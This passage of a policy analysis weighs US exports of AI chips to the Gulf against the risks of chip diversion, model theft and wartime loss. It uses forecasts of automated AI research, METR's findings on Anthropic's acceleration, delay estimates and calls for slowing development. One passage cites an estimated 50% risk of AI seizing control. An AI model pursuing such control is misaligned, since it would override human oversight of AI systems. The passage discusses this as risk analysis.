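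CSIS expects "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States relies on Gulf energy to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology. Yacoubian and Zabin think this will tie Washington to a region from which it officially wants to step back. They also call Gulf energy increasingly indispensable to AI's growth, which is too strong because the planned capacity is only a few percent of the world's. The Gulf could, however, become indispensable to a developer that put its largest site there.

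Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published in August, after the strikes, treats location more as a choice. It aims to establish which kinds of work can safely go to which countries, and under what conditions, before construction makes those decisions too expensive to change. It groups the dangers into theft and sabotage, foreign law, dependence on the host country, and physical attack.

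Dependence on a host government and physical attack are separate risks because they require different remedies. A host government that threatens to cut off access is applying political pressure, and the United States can bargain with it. An agreement with the host cannot guarantee that the chips would survive a missile attack. Reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences help, but they are expensive and may fail against a long campaign of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

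The Brookings paper also argues that the danger depends on who operates a site, what work it does, and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. By these criteria, an American company runs a fairly small risk if it uses chips in Abu Dhabi to answer customers' questions, but a large one if it trains its most advanced model at a site run by G42, even though both would count as American use of Gulf chips.

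The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google is one of the eight companies the July rule exempts. The analysis doesn't obviously favour Google, since much of it is a warning about building abroad.

Both think tanks raise a problem besides the loss of chips. If important American computing clusters are in the Gulf, the United States may feel obliged to defend them. The missiles and ships this requires would be unavailable elsewhere, perhaps near Taiwan, where the chips are made.

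### Diversion and stolen models

A Chinese company can get American compute from the Gulf by smuggling the chips out or renting them there. Brookings notes that a person can carry off individual chips such as the H100, while the much larger processors made by Cerebras are harder to steal.

Rented chips stay in the data centre, so counting them wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was using them. BIS's November rule requires a licence if a supplier knows that a data centre will give companies based in China or other restricted countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the agency's measure of computing power. That limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, or less than 1 percent of what Washington approved for G42 in 2025. A Chinese developer couldn't do much frontier work below it.

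Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and customers that train models for them. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) adds that BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

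Suppliers still depend on what data centre operators tell them. Nvidia can ask G42 for a list of customers but can't easily see who is behind each account. Checking this takes inspectors and access to records.

In 2024 the Commerce Department offered data centres general permission to receive chips if they disclosed their customers and accepted on-site inspections by American officials, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The department also planned to limit how many chips each site could receive. The November rule abolished this programme along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

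The Gulf deals have their own safeguards, but few details are public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had to meet "very strict conditions" to get its Emirati licences. People familiar with the approvals for G42 and Humain refused to give Bloomberg details of the security terms, according to NDTV Profit. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. Without published terms or inspection results, outsiders can't tell whether these arrangements are stricter or looser than the 2024 programme.

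Theft of a model could do more harm than the loss of many chips. If a developer can send a 5-terabyte model to Abu Dhabi in an hour, a thief with the same connection can copy it out just as fast. A thief inside the host country might not need to move it, since the chips to run it would already be there. Brookings also warns that an intruder with covert access could watch or manipulate a system without taking anything.

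This risk depends heavily on who operates the data centre. Marks told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. An American operator can limit who enters the building, vet its own staff and restrict how much data leaves the site each day. But the host country may have legal powers to demand access, as Brookings points out, and even close allies have intelligence services with their own aims.

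### The usable share in peace and war

The usable share in a crisis should count only the capacity that American developers could switch to their own work within a few weeks. In the table, "peace" means an AI emergency while the Gulf is quiet, and "war" means an AI emergency during a regional conflict like that of 2026. American companies would reportedly operate 80 percent of the chips in the UAE framework and 67 percent of those for Qatar. The other inputs are judgements based on the evidence above.

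| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-operated chips that developers could use | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| State companies' chips that developers could use | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Usable share in peace: UAE** | **0.24** | **0.42** | **0.74** |
| **Usable share in peace: Qatar** | **0.20** | **0.37** | **0.70** |
| Capacity still working and connected in a war | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Usable share in war: UAE** | **0** | **0.21** | **0.59** |
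| **Usable share in war: Qatar** | **0** | **0.18** | **0.56** |

The low peacetime values apply if cloud companies keep serving their regional customers and developers don't trust the sites with their best models. The high ones apply if developers have signed leases in advance and can move customer work to the Gulf to free chips in the United States. State companies' chips could be worth as much as 0.50 because Humain's October 2026 plan sets aside about 60 percent of its capacity for an American client. If these companies keep all their chips, the value is zero.

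The low value for wartime is zero because Iran completely disabled Amazon's Bahrain region and affected all three of its zones in the UAE. The high value is for a war in which air defences protect most sites and the cables survive. The middle value of one-half is little more than a guess, since there has been only one such war and it damaged ordinary cloud facilities.

A war would do less additional harm to American developers than these shares suggest. Suppose that half of Qatar's 300,000 chips would otherwise have gone to American developers. With the middle values, they would lose the use of about 95,000 chips in peace and 123,000 in war. The usable share falls by half in a war, but the loss grows by less than a third, because developers couldn't use most of the chips even in peace.

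## How timelines and takeoff speed change the answer

The date when AI starts doing most AI research determines how many of the exported chips will be in place by then, and the speed of the takeoff determines how much the loss of each chip matters. A takeoff in 2027 would begin before most of the chips had reached the Middle East, so exports would not necessarily do more harm if powerful AI arrived sooner.

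### Forecasts of an automated AI researcher

The AI Futures Project publishes detailed forecasts with some of the shortest timelines. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers in the same way. The Superhuman AI Researcher is closer to the point when exported chips would matter most.

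The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved much earlier in a few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which implies a takeoff lasting months.

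They reached these dates by extrapolating several trends, which gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods aren't independent, since most rely on data about the same company, Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, the speed-up they now think has happened had less than a 4 percent chance even in the group's most aggressive model. Since one report changed their forecast this much, the forecast could change back.

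Other forecasters are more cautious. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle whose premises other experts dispute.

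Short timelines don't have to come with fast takeoffs. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the training a developer needs before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely without much changing when takeoff starts. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, then gave a 20 percent chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after January 2035, by which time most of the chips in the current deals will have been scrapped.

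### Chips in place when a takeoff begins

By mid-2027 the region could have at most about 176,000 of the chips, or 7 percent of the roughly 2.6 million that the UAE, Qatar, Humain and Israel would have by 2030 if all the promised deliveries arrived. This estimate assumes that the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are full, Humain has installed its first 6,000 chips, and Qatar receives its allowance at an even pace. It is probably too high, because Washington announced Qatar's deal only in November 2026 and new data centres take time to build.

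The table compares the exports with all the AI compute in the world at three possible dates for the start of a takeoff.

| Start of takeoff | Exports' share with all promised chips | Exports' share with authorised chips only |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | About 0.5% at most | About 0.5% at most |
| End of 2028 | 1–4% | 0.2–0.6% |
| End of 2030 | 0.2–2% | Under 0.3% |

These shares are based on a world total of 32 to 44 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, growing 2.5-fold a year. The high end for 2030 assumes growth slows to 1.5-fold a year after 2028. The low ends count exported chips as Blackwells, and the high ends count them as Vera Rubins, except for those approved in 2025.

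If all the promised chips arrive, the exports' share of the world's AI compute peaks around the end of 2028. Most of the chips would not have arrived in time for a takeoff in 2027. By 2030 they would be installed, but they would make up a smaller share because the rest of the world would have far more compute. If only the authorised chips arrive, the share doesn't peak in late 2028, because a fixed allowance can't keep up with growing supply. The worry that exports will do the most harm around 2028 to 2030 therefore depends on the US government approving far more chips than it has so far.

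An early takeoff also leaves the United States more choices. Chips that haven't left the factory can still go to American developers, and G42's licence-free access expires in April 2027. If AI began to automate research that summer, the US government could keep most of the promised chips at home. Developers would need buildings with enough power to run them, but finding those is easier than recovering chips from a working data centre in Doha.

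### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Most of the recent shift in forecasts came from a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The paper concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

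The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

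There are good reasons for caution about this figure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement in AI's general usefulness. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could show others how to go faster.

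METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but people still direct the research. A twofold speed-up with people in charge is also different from a takeoff that sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, sets out a condition for the second. AI progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if:

**return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1**

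The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this term at 1. The last term is the number of points that a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds to the capabilities index, which is about 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 only if each extra point of capability makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

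The best available estimate of the return was about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. The economists thought fourfold was probably too high, so the true return may have been lower, but they expected the return to rise as models improved.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The paper cites one study in which algorithms improved tenfold a year. If that figure were right and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent. Anthropic's engineers would already have passed it, if their reports were accurate.

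Newer self-reports suggest the same thing. Anthropic staff told METR in October that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. A doubling would exceed the 15 percent threshold if the two models were less than five points apart. But METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up one person may not speed up the whole company.

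Even a takeoff that begins this way could slow down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* separates the initial speed-up from what follows. Progress slows again if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Adding AI researchers also brings diminishing returns when they work on the same problems in parallel. If progress did slow, developers would need more chips to keep accelerating, and the takeoff could last years.

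### Compute or ideas

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. But AI assistance uses a growing amount of compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to coding assistance for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures past algorithmic improvements by how much compute they save. Three techniques that work even on small models together cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about 3.5. Improvements that need a large computing budget can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. A developer with few chips can therefore use some improvements but not the most valuable ones, even if it knows about them.

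That finding explains why a company with 35,000 chips, such as G42, would struggle to reach the frontier. It matters less for OpenAI, which could lose 2 percent of its chips and still use every technique it could before, though its experiments would be slightly slower or smaller.

Better algorithms could also shorten the delay caused by missing chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. If compute also triples each year, the combined gain is about 10.5-fold a year. Losing 5 percent of compute would then set developers back by 8 days, compared with 17 if algorithms stayed the same.

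This calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate with fewer chips. If researchers need chips to test every new idea, a lasting loss of compute slows their improvement too, and the delay returns to about 17 days. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

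### Three cases

The table applies the accounting formula to three cases. The middle case uses the UAE framework's share of American supply and rounded versions of the earlier middle estimates of the displacement rate and the usable share. The low and high cases vary all three inputs.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports as a share of American supply | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Displacement rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
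| Usable share | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Compute lost** | **0.5%** | **2.1%** | **10%** |
| Delay if compute triples each year | 2 days | 7 days | 35 days |
| Delay if compute grows 1.5-fold each year | 5 days | 19 days | 95 days |

The high case is a stress test, since nobody has proposed sending a tenth of American supply to places where American developers could use none of it. Even the middle case would require exports to grow as fast as the world's supply. If all the promised chips arrive but the deals don't expand, the exports will equal about 2 to 5 percent of American compute at the end of 2028. With the middle values for displacement and use, the delay is two to five days, or less than a day for a takeoff in mid-2027.

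The last row matters because growth in compute may well slow, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. Investors will want to see results before paying for the next expansion, and each new project takes longer than the last.

The formula also leaves out a possible gain from chips that American developers can use abroad and would never have had at home. In the low case, half of the exported chips are of this kind, and American developers can use four-fifths of them. That gives them 2 percent more compute. After subtracting the 0.5 percent they lose, their net gain is 1.5 percent, or about five days.

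In the middle case, the gain is 1.4 percent, which reduces the net loss from 2.1 to 0.7 percent and the delay from seven days to about two. In the high case, there is no gain. Exports can therefore help American developers even in a very fast takeoff if the usable share is larger than the displacement rate.

A takeoff might not follow the pattern behind these delays, because developers would have to rely mostly on the chips they already had. Suppose it would last 18 months without any loss of compute. The middle case would lengthen it by 6 days if progress depends on the square root of compute, or by 12 days if progress is proportional to compute. Both results are close enough to the table's 7 days that the choice of model matters less than how many chips go abroad and who can use them.

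### What a delay is worth

A week's delay could decide a very close race, but it would matter little in a slow transition. To estimate the chance of a race that close, suppose the American lead over China at the critical point is equally likely to be any length from zero to 400 days, so that the average matches the Institute for Progress's estimate of about 200 days. A seven-day delay would then erase the lead in 7 cases out of 400, or about 1.8 percent.

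In a slow transition, the loss is mainly economic. Suppose AI adds $500 billion more to American output each year than it did the year before. If every improvement arrives seven days late, annual output is about $10 billion lower than it would have been. The table applies both assumptions to the three delays.

| Delay | Fast takeoff: chance of losing the lead | Slow takeoff: output lost per year |
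|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.5% | $3 billion |
| 7 days | 1.8% | $10 billion |
| 35 days | 8.8% | $48 billion |

These figures are illustrative, but they show how large the benefits of an alliance would have to be. In a fast takeoff, exporting the chips is worthwhile in the middle case if the partnership raises the chance of keeping the lead by at least 1.8 percentage points. Someone who gives a fast takeoff around 2028 a one-in-four chance would divide that threshold by four, since the loss occurs only if the takeoff does. They would also have to weigh any benefits in slower scenarios.

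Security could easily change the chance by that much. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company built a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft could erase the entire lead. Putting American models in Gulf data centres might make theft more likely, or the deals might make it less likely, perhaps by removing Chinese equipment and contractors. A change of two percentage points in either direction would outweigh the loss of compute in the middle case.

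In a slow takeoff, Gulf investment offsets only part of the cost. The four large AI deals involving Gulf funds totaled $103 billion. Investors expect a return, so the United States benefits only to the extent that Gulf funds offer better terms than the next-best investor. If Gulf funds had supplied all $103 billion and accepted returns two percentage points lower than other investors, American companies would have saved about $2 billion a year. That would nearly cover the cost in the low case but not in the middle one.

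Chip sales also add less than their price suggests. Qatar's chips are worth at least $20 billion, while the American trade surplus with Qatar was $2.4 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. But if Nvidia would have made and sold 90 percent of those chips anyway, the deal adds only about $1 billion a year in sales. The rest of the alliance benefit would have to come from military help, diplomatic support or secure oil supplies. These could be worth far more than $10 billion a year, but the benefit includes only what Washington wouldn't have received without the chips.

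### Partners in a fast takeoff

A partner's existing power stations could be very useful in a fast takeoff, although people usually treat compute as the concern for a fast takeoff and alliances as the concern for a slow one. A developer that had filled its American sites couldn't build another within months, but it might be able to rent a working one in Abu Dhabi. That site would have to exist already, so someone who expects a fast takeoff in 2029 could support a data centre there in 2026, if they trusted its operator and defences.

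Partners would matter even more if governments tried to limit AI development. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which is about 100 times the delay in the high case. If exports even slightly changed the odds of such an agreement, that could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

It isn't clear whether exporting chips to allies would help or hinder an agreement to limit compute. Such an agreement would have to cover the countries that host large data centres. Gulf governments that need American chips might accept inspections in return for continued supply. But each additional host is another government that has to agree and another place where someone could break the rules. The chips would be easier to track if they were all in the United States.

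Long-standing alliances could also matter within weeks during a takeoff, because Washington might need a host country to shut down a data centre or refuse a Chinese customer without waiting for a court order. A government that trusted the United States would be more likely to agree. In the UAE's case, though, chip exports probably didn't create that trust.

### Chips in a slow takeoff

Compute still matters if the takeoff is slow. The takeoff could be slow because research needs more chips than developers can get. Developers would then want every available chip for years, and a lasting loss of 2 percent would hold them back throughout. But they would also have time to build more data centres and order more chips, and the exported chips would meanwhile wear out.

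In the long run, exports could even leave American developers with more compute. If Gulf orders persuaded chipmakers to build 1 percent more capacity by 2035, and American developers received their usual share of it, those developers would reach each level of compute about three days sooner, assuming compute still tripled each year. This would help in a takeoff that started late and moved fast, since by then the original exports would have no direct effect. But the gain depends on other buyers not placing the same orders if the Gulf didn't.

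A late takeoff also leaves more time for an alliance to produce benefits or to break down. It therefore favours exports only if the alliance lasts, or if revenue from the deals has funded something useful by the time the alliance ends.

### Those who want slower development

The calculation so far treats every lost day as harmful. Many people in AI now disagree. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not.

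Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks companies should probably slow down now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of AI seizing control at about 50% if people build it as fast and as easily as they can. Someone who shares this view might see a seven-day delay at American companies as a small benefit.

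Exporting chips is a poor way to slow AI down. The chips keep running abroad, where their operators could train models or serve customers without being bound by any promise American developers make. If Gulf orders also pay for new factories, the world ends up with more compute. A deliberate slowdown would limit what developers do with their chips, wherever the chips are.

Someone who wants a slowdown may also want American developers to keep the lead that allows them to slow down, and exports could shrink that lead. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't settle whether the Gulf deals are good or bad. It makes the question less about how much compute American developers have and more about who controls the world's compute and whether they would agree to limits.
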